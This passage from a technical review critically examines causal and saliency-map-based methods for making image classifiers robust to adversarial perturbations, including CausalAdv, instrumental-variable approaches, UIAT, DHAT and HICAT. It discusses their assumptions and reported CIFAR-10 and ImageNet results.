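They may not be the only reason. The group acknowledges that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Cleaning spurious patterns out of the data would presumably leave them in place. (Another rival account blames superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.)

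The experiment also provides little evidence about causes, because both definitions are about correlation. The grass behind a cow can be a robust feature, since a large green area survives a change of 8/255, but the grass doesn't make the animal a cow. The fine texture of a cat's fur does come from the cat, but it might not be a robust feature, because a tiny perturbation might reverse it. A defender who selects robust features may therefore not get causal ones, and one who selects causal features may not get robust ones.

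In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical example in which the class $y$ fixes the centre $y\mu$ of the bell-shaped distribution from which the features are drawn. No hidden factor, or confounder, influences both the class and the features. If the features vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose the first feature averages $\pm1$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages $\pm0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier then computes $x_1 + 250x_2$. A typical example of the positive class scores $1 + 25 = 26$. An attacker who lowers both features by 0.2 changes the score to $0.8 - 25 = -24.2$, so the classifier gets it wrong. The attack succeeds because the classifier relies on a precise but small signal, not because of a spurious correlation, since both features are direct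 effects of the class.

This means that removing spurious patterns might not be enough to make a classifier robust. It does not refute the causal view, since real photographs also contain such patterns.

### CausalAdv

Several groups have turned the view into a training method by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image $X$ into content $C$, which also determines the label $Y$, and style $S$, which covers everything else:

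$$C \to X \leftarrow S, \qquad C \to Y, \qquad (X, Y, \theta) \to E .$$

The perturbation $E$ depends on the image $X$, the label and the network's weights $\theta$, since an attacker computes it from all three. Adding $E$ to $X$ gives the attacked image $X'$.

In this graph, style has no influence on the label, but the two become correlated once the image is known. For example, a patch of fur that looks grey could be white fur in shade or grey fur in sunlight, so learning about the light also tells you about the fur. Zhang and colleagues call this correlation spurious and attribute adversarial vulnerability to networks relying on it too much. "Spurious" seems too harsh a word, because a careful observer should take the light into account. The problem arises when an attacker can disturb how the network does this.

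Their method accordingly tries to keep the link the same under attack, without removing it. The ideal objective is

$$\min_\theta\; d\big(P(Y|X),\,P_\theta(Y|X')\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y|X,s),\,P_\theta(Y|X',s)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Nobody observes style directly, so they estimate it from the network's last internal layer. The directions that the final classifier uses stand for content, and the remaining directions stand for style. Their proof that this makes the two independent assumes that the layer's values follow a Gaussian distribution. A second classifier $g$ predicts the label from the estimated style $\hat s$, alongside the main classifier $h$. With CE for the cross-entropy loss, the training loss becomes

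$$\mathrm{CE}(h(x'),y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(h(x),y)+\lambda\big[\mathrm{CE}(g(\hat s(x')),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(g(\hat s(x)),y)\big].$$

Setting $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to zero reduces the loss to the one that Mądry's group uses for adversarial training. A variant of the loss reduces in the same way to TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that trains a network to keep its output on an attacked image close to its output on the clean one. Zhang and colleagues point out these similarities themselves.

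On CIFAR-10 with a large network, the extra terms modestly raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 49.58% to 51.56% for standard adversarial training and from 52.46% to 54.09% for TRADES. On a smaller network, accuracy was only slightly lower under an attack that also targeted the extra terms than under ordinary PGD (51.68% against 51.82%), so the gain remains under at least one attack designed with knowledge of the method.

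It is less clear whether the gain has anything to do with style. The second classifier gives the internal layer extra training on attacked images, which might help no matter which directions the classifier uses as input. Replacing the estimated style with randomly chosen directions would show how much the causal reasoning contributes.

### What an instrumental variable is

Other groups use instrumental variables, a tool from economics. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) introduces the tool with David Card's research on schooling and pay. People with more schooling earn more, but ability and family background may affect both. Card used the distance to the nearest college as an instrumental variable, something that affects schooling but is unrelated to ability and family background.

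Suppose, with invented numbers, that living near a college adds half a year of schooling on average and \$1,000 to yearly pay. If the college affects pay only by way of schooling, a full year of schooling is worth \$2,000. In general,

$$\text{effect of } X \text{ on } Y = \frac{\text{change in } Y \text{ caused by the instrument}}{\text{change in } X \text{ caused by the instrument}} .$$

The calculation is valid if the instrument changes $X$ (relevance), has no connection with the hidden confounders (independence), and influences $Y$ only through $X$ (exclusion). For example, if people near colleges also have better-paid jobs close by, exclusion fails and the estimate is too high.

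### Masks as an instrument

Tang and colleagues assume that a hidden confounder, such as local texture or faint shadows, influences both the image and the label. Their example is a digit classifier that counts vertical edges to recognise a "1". As an instrument they use a mask inspired by the retina, which samples the image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere. They place it at nine positions and assume that the causal part of the network's output grows in proportion to the share of the image that the mask $r$ covers, $\alpha_r$, while the confounder's part stays constant:

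$$y_r \approx \alpha_r T + c .$$

Training then adds a penalty for each pair of masks. Under their assumption it simplifies to

$$\big|\alpha_j y_i - \alpha_i y_j\big| = |\alpha_j - \alpha_i|\,|c| ,$$

which pushes the confounder's contribution $c$ towards zero whenever the two masks cover different shares of the image.

Relevance clearly holds because the mask changes the image, and so does independence because the mask positions are fixed in advance. Exclusion is much harder to defend. A mask that hides part of a dog also hides the texture there, so it changes the confounding pattern along with the causal one. Tang and colleagues rely on this in their informal explanation, where local patterns appear and disappear as the mask moves, but they treat the same patterns as constant in their equation.

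A more basic difficulty is what $Y$ stands for. If $Y$ is the network's prediction, the network computes it from the image alone, so no confounder can affect it by another route. A defender can measure the image's effect by changing any pixel and running the network again, and so doesn't need an instrument, whereas economists need one because they cannot assign people to extra years of school. If $Y$ is the true label, covering part of a finished photograph cannot change it, so the instrument's effect on $Y$ is zero.

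The method could still work as a way of training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 43.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 without using any adversarial examples. Adversarial training with PGD reached 43.18% in the same set-up and was less accurate on clean images (83.94% against 86.89%). Combining the two gave 54.21% under AutoAttack. On mini-ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photographs, the method alone reached only 8.73%, compared with 13.52% for adversarial training and 19.30% for the combination.

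Much of the benefit seems to come from the masks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ordinary training scored 0% under AutoAttack. Training on masked images without the penalty scored 18.32%, and adding the penalty raised this to 23.05%, so the causal formula accounts for about a fifth of the final score.

### The attack as an instrument

Kim and colleagues make a bolder choice and use the attack itself. They run a clean image and its attacked version through part of an adversarially trained network, and take the difference between the internal features as the instrument:

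$$Z = F_{\text{adv}} - F_{\text{natural}} .$$

The attacked features $F_{\text{adv}}$ are the treatment. The outcome is a set of "causal features" that lead to the correct label. Two small networks then compete. One, $h$, learns a correction to the features that restores the right answer, while the other, $g$, looks for distortions that make $h$ fail:

$$\min_h \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\big\{\log G - \Omega\big(h(g(Z))\big)\big\}\cdot \Omega\big(g(Z)\big)\Big].$$

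Here $G$ encodes the correct label, and $\Omega$ gives the log-probabilities after its input is added to the natural features. A deployed classifier cannot use $h$, because $h$ needs the clean image. Instead, the group trains a new network with an extra term that pulls its output on attacked features towards its output on the corrected ones.

They check all three conditions. Relevance holds almost automatically, since the treatment is the natural features plus the instrument. For exclusion, they feed $Z$ alone into the rest of the network, find an accuracy of 0.0%, and conclude that $Z$ contains no helpful information about the label. But an uninformative input would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a network that always gave the same answer would be right one time in ten. A score of zero means that the network never picks the correct class. $Z$ therefore carries a good deal of information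 about the label, which is expected because it is designed to push the network away from that label.

They argue that $Z$ is independent of hidden confounders because adversarially trained networks classify many attacked images correctly. That result has no obvious bearing on independence, and there is good reason to think $Z$ is connected with the confounders. PGD computes each perturbation from the image and its label, as Zhang and colleagues show in their graph, so any confounder that affects the image can also affect the perturbation.

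On CIFAR-10, the training term raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by between 0.6 and 3.9 points across three networks and five kinds of adversarial training. The largest gains were over the most basic form of adversarial training, and most of the others were close to one point. A simpler interpretation of these gains is that $h$ acts as a teacher, because it receives the clean image and the correct label and passes on information from them.

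### Adversarial double machine learning

Double machine learning deals with confounders that researchers can observe. Suppose they want to know how the dose of a drug affects blood pressure, when a patient's history $x$ influences both. They fit one model that predicts blood pressure $y$ from the history and another that predicts the dose $t$ from the history. They then ask whether the unexplained part of the dose, $v$, predicts the unexplained part of the blood pressure:

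$$\hat\theta = \frac{(y - \mathbb{E}[y|x])\cdot v}{\|v\|^2} .$$

To avoid bias from overfitting, they fit the two models on one half of the data and estimate $\theta$ on the other.

*Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023) puts the image in the place of the patient's history and the perturbation in the place of the drug. The method uses no instrument, but it has a similar requirement, which is that the dose must vary for reasons the history does not explain. Patients with the same history may well receive different doses, but PGD calculates the perturbation from the image, the label and the network, with its random starting point as the main source of chance variation.

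After a series of approximations, the quantity they call the causal parameter is the familiar gradient of the network's output with respect to the perturbation, multiplied by a weight. It is causal in the sense that it describes the effect of intervening on the network's input, and measuring it doesn't require assuming a causal graph. But it describes how sensitive the network is, and doesn't distinguish the features that make something a dog from those that merely tend to appear with dogs.

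Computing this parameter during training would be too expensive, so Lee and colleagues replace it with a weighted loss:

$$\tau\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x+t),y) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x),y), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{p} - 1 ,$$

where $p$ is the network's confidence in the wrong class. A confidence of 0.25 gives a weight of 3, a confidence of 0.5 gives 1, and a confidence of 0.9 gives only 0.11. The loss therefore concentrates on images that the attack only just manages to flip. It ignores attacks that fail. The group applies it for ten passes through the data, after ordinary adversarial training. In each batch, half of the images get the usual loss and half get the new one.

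The reported gains are large. For ResNet-18, a small standard network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 49.5% to 55.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.5%. For a stronger model, trained with additional synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 64.0% to 70.5%.

The ablations are puzzling, though. When the new loss also included failed attacks, ResNet-18 scored 49.2% and the whole gain disappeared. Without splitting the batches, it scored 51.0%. In statistics, splitting works because one half of the data never influences the models fitted on the other. Here both halves update the same network, and an image can appear in either half over many batches, so splitting doesn't keep them separate. Something else must explain the extra 4.6 points. If the result holds up in independent tests, the method would be a valuable way to reweight difficult examples, whether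 or not its causal derivation is sound.

### A bottleneck and a generative model

Two more recent lines of work aim for robustness without depending on adversarial training. The first builds on the information bottleneck, which trains a network to form an internal code $Z$ that keeps information about the label and discards other information about the image. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, add a causal term:

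$$-I(Z;Y) + \alpha I(Z;X) + \beta\sum_{i\ne j}\|w_i - w_j\| .$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The instrument is random noise added to the network's internal features, and $w_i$ is the change in output per unit of noise in sample $i$. The last term therefore rewards a network whose output responds to the noise at a steady rate.

Random noise easily meets the first two conditions. However, those features mix content and style, and the noise disturbs both, so $w_i$ measures the network's response to everything in them. The group's graph treats style as a hidden cause of both the image and the prediction, which raises the same problem with $Y$ as the masks do.

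The method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 41.84% with an ordinary bottleneck to 53.71% on handwritten digits, and from 3.98% to 14.06% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Adversarial training with PGD did better on both, at 69.84% and 41.87%. *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to larger image datasets and to vision transformers, and reports that it also improves robustness when combined with adversarial training.

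The second line of work uses a generative classifier. An ordinary classifier goes straight from an image to a label. A generative one asks, for each class, how likely that class would be to produce this image:

$$p(y|x) \propto p(x|y)\,p(y) .$$

*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph in which the label, a possible perturbation $M$ and all other factors jointly produce the image and the features that a standard network extracts from it. This design is appealing because the model can attribute odd details to $M$ and keep the right label. However, the model is trained only on clean images, with $M$ set to zero, and the printed training objective contains no term for the part of the model that estimates $M$ at test time. It is therefore unclear how the model would learn to recognise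 an attack.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 80% under 30-step PGD with a budget of 0.05, and was about 50% with a budget of 0.1. These budgets limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so they can allow much less change than they appear to. With pixel values between 0 and 1, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, about 17 times the larger budget. The model does improve on the baseline network without the generative part, whose accuracy fell below 20% even at small budgets. In a later version, published in 2025, Zhao and colleagues tried the method with several other underlying networks, but the results give little idea of how it would perform at the standard budget.

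### Is "causal" an assumption or a measurement?

A sceptic could say that "causal" in these papers is a label for what the researchers already believe about images. This is largely true of the graphs, which Zhang and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both say they drew from outside knowledge because learning a graph from data as complex as photographs is too hard. The causal account could also be circular. If "causal" just means whatever a small perturbation cannot change, then attacks exploit non-causal features by definition.

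Defenders of the view can reply that all causal inference starts from assumptions, and that good assumptions lead to testable predictions. Tang and colleagues tested one such prediction on artificial images in which a geometric shape caused the label and coloured blocks were only correlated with it. PGD fooled an ordinary network mainly by altering the blocks, but had to alter the shapes to fool a network trained with their penalty. This is the best evidence for the view, because the true causes were known. It is also the easiest case, since the cause and the correlate are separate objects in the image.

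For real photographs, the main evidence is that robust accuracy improves. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with PGD adversarial training as the baseline.

| Method | Network | Assumed source of the error | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | Style, which does not cause the label | 49.6% | 51.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | A hidden cause of both image and label | 43.2% | 54.2% |
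| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Unknown confounders, unrelated to the perturbation | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | The perturbation's direct effect on the output | 49.5% | 55.6% |

The papers assume conflicting causal graphs. The confounder influences the label in one graph, while style has no effect on the label in another. One paper treats the perturbation as independent of the confounders, and another treats it as caused by the image. These assumptions cannot all be right, yet every method beats its baseline, so better results are weak evidence that a method's graph is correct.

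The baselines also vary between papers by more than some of the improvements. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 gave 43.0% in one paper and 49.5% in another by the same three researchers, who stopped training early in the second to prevent overfitting. That 49.5% is higher than Kim and colleagues' best ResNet-18 result with causal features, which was 48.5%. This suggests that choosing carefully when to stop training can matter as much as a causal model of the data.

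## The view that maps can steer adversarial training

Methods such as CausalAdv use causal graphs that describe images in general, whereas a map describes one image and so could be used to direct training to particular pixels.

Ordinary adversarial training allows the attacker the same budget at every pixel and scores only the network's output. The network can then do well on attacked training images by relying on details that don't help with new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. If a map identified the pixels that should determine the label, training could discourage the network from relying on the rest. A map might also save computing time by replacing some of the steps that PGD needs to find an attack.

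One objection is that adversarial training already uses something very like a map. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so training pushes hardest where the network is most sensitive. To help, a separate map has to supply information that this gradient lacks.

### Penalising the gradient itself

The earliest methods flattened the gradient map. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the noisy gradients that people smooth to get a readable map are the same gradients that attackers use. Smoothing the picture may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. They preferred to train the network so that its gradients were small to begin with, using a penalty that Drucker and LeCun had introduced in 1992 for other purposes:

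$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This follows from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that smaller gradients limit how much an attacker can raise the loss within the budget. But the penalty controls the gradients only at the clean image, so the loss could still rise steeply a short distance away.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various fonts. The penalty worked well against FGSM examples made to fool other networks, and it generally beat training on FGSM examples when the perturbations allowed were large. The networks still seemed vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them, the kind used to measure robust accuracy. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against direct attacks.

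The idea has since worked better at a larger scale. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applies a gradient penalty to a vision transformer, using only unaltered ImageNet pictures. The network withstood 100-step PGD well, and training took 60% of the computation of adversarial training with three PGD steps. This supports the claim that gradients matter for robustness, but it is little evidence about whether maps can steer training, because the penalty reduces the gradient at every pixel without using information about which pixels most need it.

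### Keeping the map stable

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalised changes in a map under attack. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among the pixels. Along a straight line from the clean image $x$ to an altered one $x'$, pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L\big(x+t(x'-x),y\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

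These contributions add up exactly to the change in the loss, $L(x',y)-L(x,y)$. The training objective looks for the allowed alteration that makes them largest, according to some measure of size $s$:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big).$$

If $s$ is the plain sum and $\lambda=1$, the two copies of $L(x,y)$ cancel and the objective becomes the one that Mądry's group uses for adversarial training. If $s$ is instead a norm and a single gradient at the clean image replaces the integral, the objective becomes a gradient penalty. Adversarial training therefore already controls the map, but only weakly, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. If an attack changes two pixels that contribute $+3.0$ and $-2.5$ to the loss, the sum is 0.5 but the absolute values add up to 5.5, so a penalty on absolute values would be much larger.

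Chen and colleagues also proved that, for a linear classifier with a standard loss, penalising the absolute values gives the same objective as adversarial training. Any benefit from the map must therefore come from the non-linear parts of a deep network.

They found little benefit for accuracy. The version closest to adversarial training adds the absolute values, with weight $\beta$, to the loss on the attacked image. It gave more stable maps on all four datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, 72% of the 100 most important pixels stayed in the top 100 when someone attacked the map, compared with 46% after ordinary adversarial training. But accuracy under attack was lower on three datasets: 88.2% versus 92.5% on handwritten digits, 70.3% versus 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 77.1% versus 83.2% on traffic signs. It was higher on photographs of flowers (47.1% versus 41.9%).

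Poor optimisation might explain some of this. The penalty requires second derivatives, which can be numerically unstable in deep networks, and it was still large when training stopped. Even so, a stable map and a stable label are evidently different goals, and training for one can make the other less stable. The more recent *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training* takes a similar approach, penalising shifts in Grad-CAM maps.

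### Using a map in place of an attack

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid computing attacks altogether. If a map $s$ is the gradient of the correct class's score, then moving each pixel against its sign should lower that score. In a two-class problem that is close to linear, this is the best direction for an attacker. With more classes, the attacker would also want to raise the score of the nearest wrong class, but Mangla and colleagues ignored this to save time. They trained on

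$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\delta, \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases} \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \alpha^t\\ -s_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ counts passes through the training data. The early perturbations are almost entirely random, and the map gradually takes over. With their setting of $\alpha$, 60% of the values are still random after ten passes and fewer than 1% after a hundred. This imitates adversarial training, in which the first attacks look like noise because the network has not yet learned anything.

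When a dataset came with boxes around the objects, they used the boxes as maps, with $s_i=1$ inside and $-1$ outside. The resulting attack darkens the whole object by 8/255 and brightens the whole background by the same amount, whereas a real perturbation varies from pixel to pixel according to the network's weights.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, an undefended network had 1.04% accuracy under five-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. Training with random noise raised this to 9.45% and training with boxes to 9.79%, so nearly all the improvement came from adding noise of any kind. PGD training reached 18.91%. At a budget of 3/255, boxes and random noise both gave 0.77%. On a flower dataset with exact outlines, the gain over random noise was larger, at 1.6 to 2.7 points.

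Finer maps worked better on CIFAR-10, but only if they came from a network that had already been adversarially trained. With a budget of 1/255, accuracy reached up to 63.3% with these maps, compared with 61.2% with noise. The same kind of map from an ordinary network gave 18.0% or less, far below the 47.7% of an undefended network. At 4/255, even the best maps left accuracy below 5%, while PGD training kept it at 61.2%. PGD seems to be effective because it follows the network as it changes, which a fixed map can't do.

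Mixing the maps with PGD was more successful. On Tiny ImageNet it raised accuracy at 1/255 from 18.9% to 20.6%, although mixing in random noise had already raised it to 19.6%. Training took 50–70% of the usual time because the boxes replaced some of the PGD attacks. The main benefit of these maps is thus shorter training. Mangla and colleagues tested them only with a weak attack and small perturbations.

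### Inverse adversarial examples

Later methods use the map to correct the network's training targets, and use PGD to generate the attacks. They build on training methods that use no map, such as TRADES, where the target for an attacked image is the network's output on the clean image. This is a bad target if that output is wrong.

Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, replaced the clean image with an inverse adversarial example, $\check x$, a slightly altered image on which the network is more likely to be right. The procedure is PGD with the sign reversed, so that each step lowers the loss:

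$$\check x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon'}\Big(\check x^t - \alpha'\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_{\mathrm{inv}}(\check x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The budget $\epsilon'$ is 4/255, half of the attacker's. The loss $L_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is the usual one plus a term that keeps the image's internal features away from those of the attacked version. To save time, all images of a class share one helpful perturbation, which changes by a single step per batch. Their full method, universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT), then minimises

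$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\hat x),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the attacked image, $p$ is the network's prediction for the inverse example, averaged over recent passes, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.11%, compared with 48.88% for TRADES and 47.68% for standard adversarial training. The gain over TRADES was larger on clean images, 85.0% against 82.5%, and each pass through the data took about 14% less time. Dong and colleagues also found that TRADES did better against perturbations larger than the standard limit of 8/255, so some of the improvement at that limit came from giving up robustness to larger perturbations.

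### DHAT and the shift to the background

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CausalAdv, asked where the extra confidence on inverse examples comes from. Their Grad-CAM maps showed attention spreading from the object to its surroundings, as if a network recognised sheep by the grass. They measured how much the highlighted region overlapped with the foreground and the background on ten ImageNet classes. As the inverse perturbation grew stronger, overlap with the background rose much more for a UIAT network than for one with standard adversarial training, while overlap with the foreground was no better.

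This measurement is partly circular. Zhang and colleagues defined the foreground as the area that a class activation map (a relative of Grad-CAM) marks strongly, and the background as the area it marks weakly, so an ear or a leg that the map missed would count as background. The experiment does show that inverse perturbations draw on regions that had seemed unimportant, but those regions could be parts of the animal rather than grass.

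Their remedy, debiased high-confidence adversarial training (DHAT), works on logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

1. Make an attacked image and an inverse example, and record their logits, $\hat z$ and $\check z$.
2. Run Grad-CAM on the clean image and mark every pixel that scores below a threshold as background.
3. Black out everything else in the inverse example and run the network on what remains. Call the resulting logits $\check z_B$.
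4. Subtract them, $\check z^* = \check z - \check z_B$, and train the network to bring its output on the attacked image close to the probabilities from $\check z^*$.

In an invented example, an image of a sheep has logits of 6 for sheep, 4 for goat and 0 for dog, which give sheep a probability of 88%. If the background is rocky and by itself gives logits of 1, 3 and 0, subtracting them leaves 5, 1 and 0, and the target for sheep rises to 98%. If the background is a meadow that gives 3, 1 and 0, subtraction leaves 3, 3 and 0, and the target falls to 49%. The network is then trained to give sheep and goat equal probability because the sheep is in a meadow, where sheep are usually found.

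DHAT also includes an orthogonality term, which removes from $\check z$ the part that points in the same direction as the background logits and rewards the length of what is left:

$$-\left\|\check z - \frac{\check z\cdot\check z_B}{\|\check z_B\|^2}\,\check z_B\right\| .$$

This term is meant to make the full image's logits harder to predict from the background's. But a network could also satisfy it by scaling up all its logits, which can make the gradient less useful to PGD, so the AutoAttack results are more trustworthy. DHAT leads UIAT by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack, compared with 1.8 points under 20-step PGD.

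Both parts of DHAT seem to contribute. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.35% without either, 49.47% with subtraction alone, 49.73% with orthogonality alone and 50.25% with both. DHAT also combines well with methods that use no maps. Adding it to adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, raised accuracy on a larger network from 51.90% to 53.69%. DHAT took about 1% more computing time than UIAT.

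### HICAT and the background-bias score

Luo and colleagues, mostly the same team, found DHAT's background subtraction too indiscriminate. Their background-removal test, described earlier, had shown that many ImageNet classes are harder to recognise without the background. They therefore developed high-confidence causally aligned training (HICAT), which adjusts how much of the background to subtract for each image.

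A separate classifier makes the diagnosis. It looks at the whole image and at a copy with Gaussian noise in place of the foreground. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities that it gives to the correct class in the two cases. The background-bias score is

$$b = \frac{s^+-s^-}{s^++s^-+\xi}, \qquad s^+=\max(p-p',0), \quad s^-=\max(p'-p,0),$$

where $\xi$ only prevents division by zero. A small network $g$ learns to predict $b$ from the image, using 1,000 examples for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. It stays fixed while the main network trains. Its prediction sets a gate, $w$, on the subtraction:

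$$w = \frac{1-g(x)}{2}, \qquad \check z^* = \check z - w\,\check z_B .$$

A score of $-1$ gives DHAT's full subtraction, and a score of $+1$ gives none. In the meadow example, a score of 0 would subtract half of the background logits and set the target for sheep at 73%. The orthogonality term has a weight of $1-|g(x)|$, so it acts mainly when the score is near zero.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the same large network, WideResNet-28-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

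| Method | Background subtracted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | None | 52.17% | 29.03% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | All | 53.10% | 30.17% | 41.70% |
| HICAT | Depends on the image | 54.56% | 31.24% | 42.85% |

HICAT also improved accuracy on clean images, from UIAT's 82.9% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10. Luo's group ran a control on CIFAR-10 that kept the losses but changed how the weights were set. Using the same weights for every image, with half of the background subtracted, gave 52.99%. Setting them by class gave 53.73%, and setting them by image gave 54.56%. About a third of HICAT's lead over UIAT thus comes from subtraction and orthogonality with fixed weights, and the rest from adjusting the weights. The individual steps are small, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point for each figure, though comparing networks on the same images reduces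 it.

The results for smaller networks are less clear. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without extra data, the HICAT paper reports 79.28% accuracy on clean images, 57.21% under PGD and 50.25% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues had already reported the same three figures for DHAT. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to match this closely, so there may be a copying error. Either way, these figures show no advantage for HICAT.

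Extra training data seems to increase the benefit. When Luo and colleagues gave every method 50,000 synthetic images, the large network's accuracy was 54.59% with UIAT, 56.92% with DHAT and 58.11% with HICAT. With 200,000, HICAT reached 61.32%. Dong's group had reported the same figure for UIAT with a million synthetic images and no map, so maps might partly substitute for data. But the two groups' training set-ups differed, and a baseline without inverse examples had reached 60.73% with the million images.

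### Does the background explain the gains?

If inverse perturbations do damage by amplifying the background, stronger ones should do more damage, and subtraction should help prevent it. Experiments support both predictions. When Zhang's group raised the inverse budget from 4/255 to 12/255, UIAT's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.5% to 65.3% on training images but fell from 52.1% to 50.9% on test images. Luo and colleagues tested budgets up to 16/255. At that budget, UIAT's accuracy fell to about 40.5%, while HICAT's stayed above 52%.

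Another possible explanation is softer targets, which are a common remedy for overfitting whatever part of the image they come from. Stronger inverse perturbations also make the network's targets more confident, and subtracting any logits that favour the correct class makes them less confident again. A suitable control would soften UIAT's targets by the same amount without using a mask.

Both papers also treat a smaller gap between training and test accuracy as evidence that a network relies less on spurious patterns. Under AutoAttack, the gap was 9.4 points for UIAT and 3.5 for DHAT. DHAT's gap was smaller mostly because it did 4.8 points worse on the training images; it did only 1.0 point better on the test images. Any method that makes the training set harder to fit could narrow the gap in a similar way.

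The choice of mask offers a more direct test. HICAT's default mask comes from Grad-CAM on a separate, fixed network, so it describes neither the network in training nor the effect of hiding any pixels. On CIFAR-10 it is also likely to be very coarse, because the last convolutional layer of a typical ResNet-18 has a grid of only 4 by 4. Luo and colleagues tried four alternatives:

| Source of the mask | What it marks | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
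|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Regions that support a network's label | 54.56% |
| Grad-CAM++ | The same, with a refined weighting | 54.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels that contribute to a network's output | 55.08% |
| SOLO | Outlines of objects | 55.62% |
| SAM | Outlines of objects | 56.10% |

The two best masks came from SOLO and SAM, which are segmentation programs. They outline objects without reference to what a classifier uses, so their masks are not explanations. This supports the idea that training benefits from knowing where the object is, rather than why a network gave its answer. With SAM's masks, DHAT reached 56.38%, slightly more than HICAT, so the adaptive gate may mainly compensate for poor masks.

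### What the bias score measures

Some parts of these methods are causal in the pixel sense. Blacking out the object and rerunning the network is an intervention, and so is comparing $p$ with $p'$. The score $p-p'$ is the drop in the network's confidence when the object is blacked out, so a positive score shows that the object matters. Luo and colleagues instead interpret a positive score as a sign that the background is helpful or neutral. To find out whether the background helps, one has to remove it and compare the network's confidence on the whole image with its confidence on the object alone.

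Some invented probabilities for the correct class show how far the two comparisons can diverge.

| Role of the background | Whole image | Background alone | Object alone | Bias score | Effect of adding the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +1 | +0.30 |
| Makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1 | 0 |
| Misleads | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1 | −0.30 |
| Outweighs an untypical object | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −1 | +0.20 |

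HICAT would keep the misleading background, because it has the same score as the helpful one. It would fully subtract the last background, which is the main reason the network leans towards the right answer. One could defend subtracting it because an attacker might exploit such a shortcut, but that isn't what the score is meant to measure.

The score also discards the size of the difference. Only one of $s^+$ and $s^-$ can be above zero, so dividing by their sum leaves little more than a plus or minus sign. A drop from 0.90 to 0.89 counts almost as much as a drop from 0.90 to 0.10. A trained classifier should nearly always be more confident when the object is visible, so most images ought to score close to $+1$. For those images the gate gives the orthogonality term almost no weight, which makes HICAT nearly the same as UIAT. HICAT's advantage over UIAT must come from the remaining images,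 or from cases where $g$ predicts a less extreme score than the true one.

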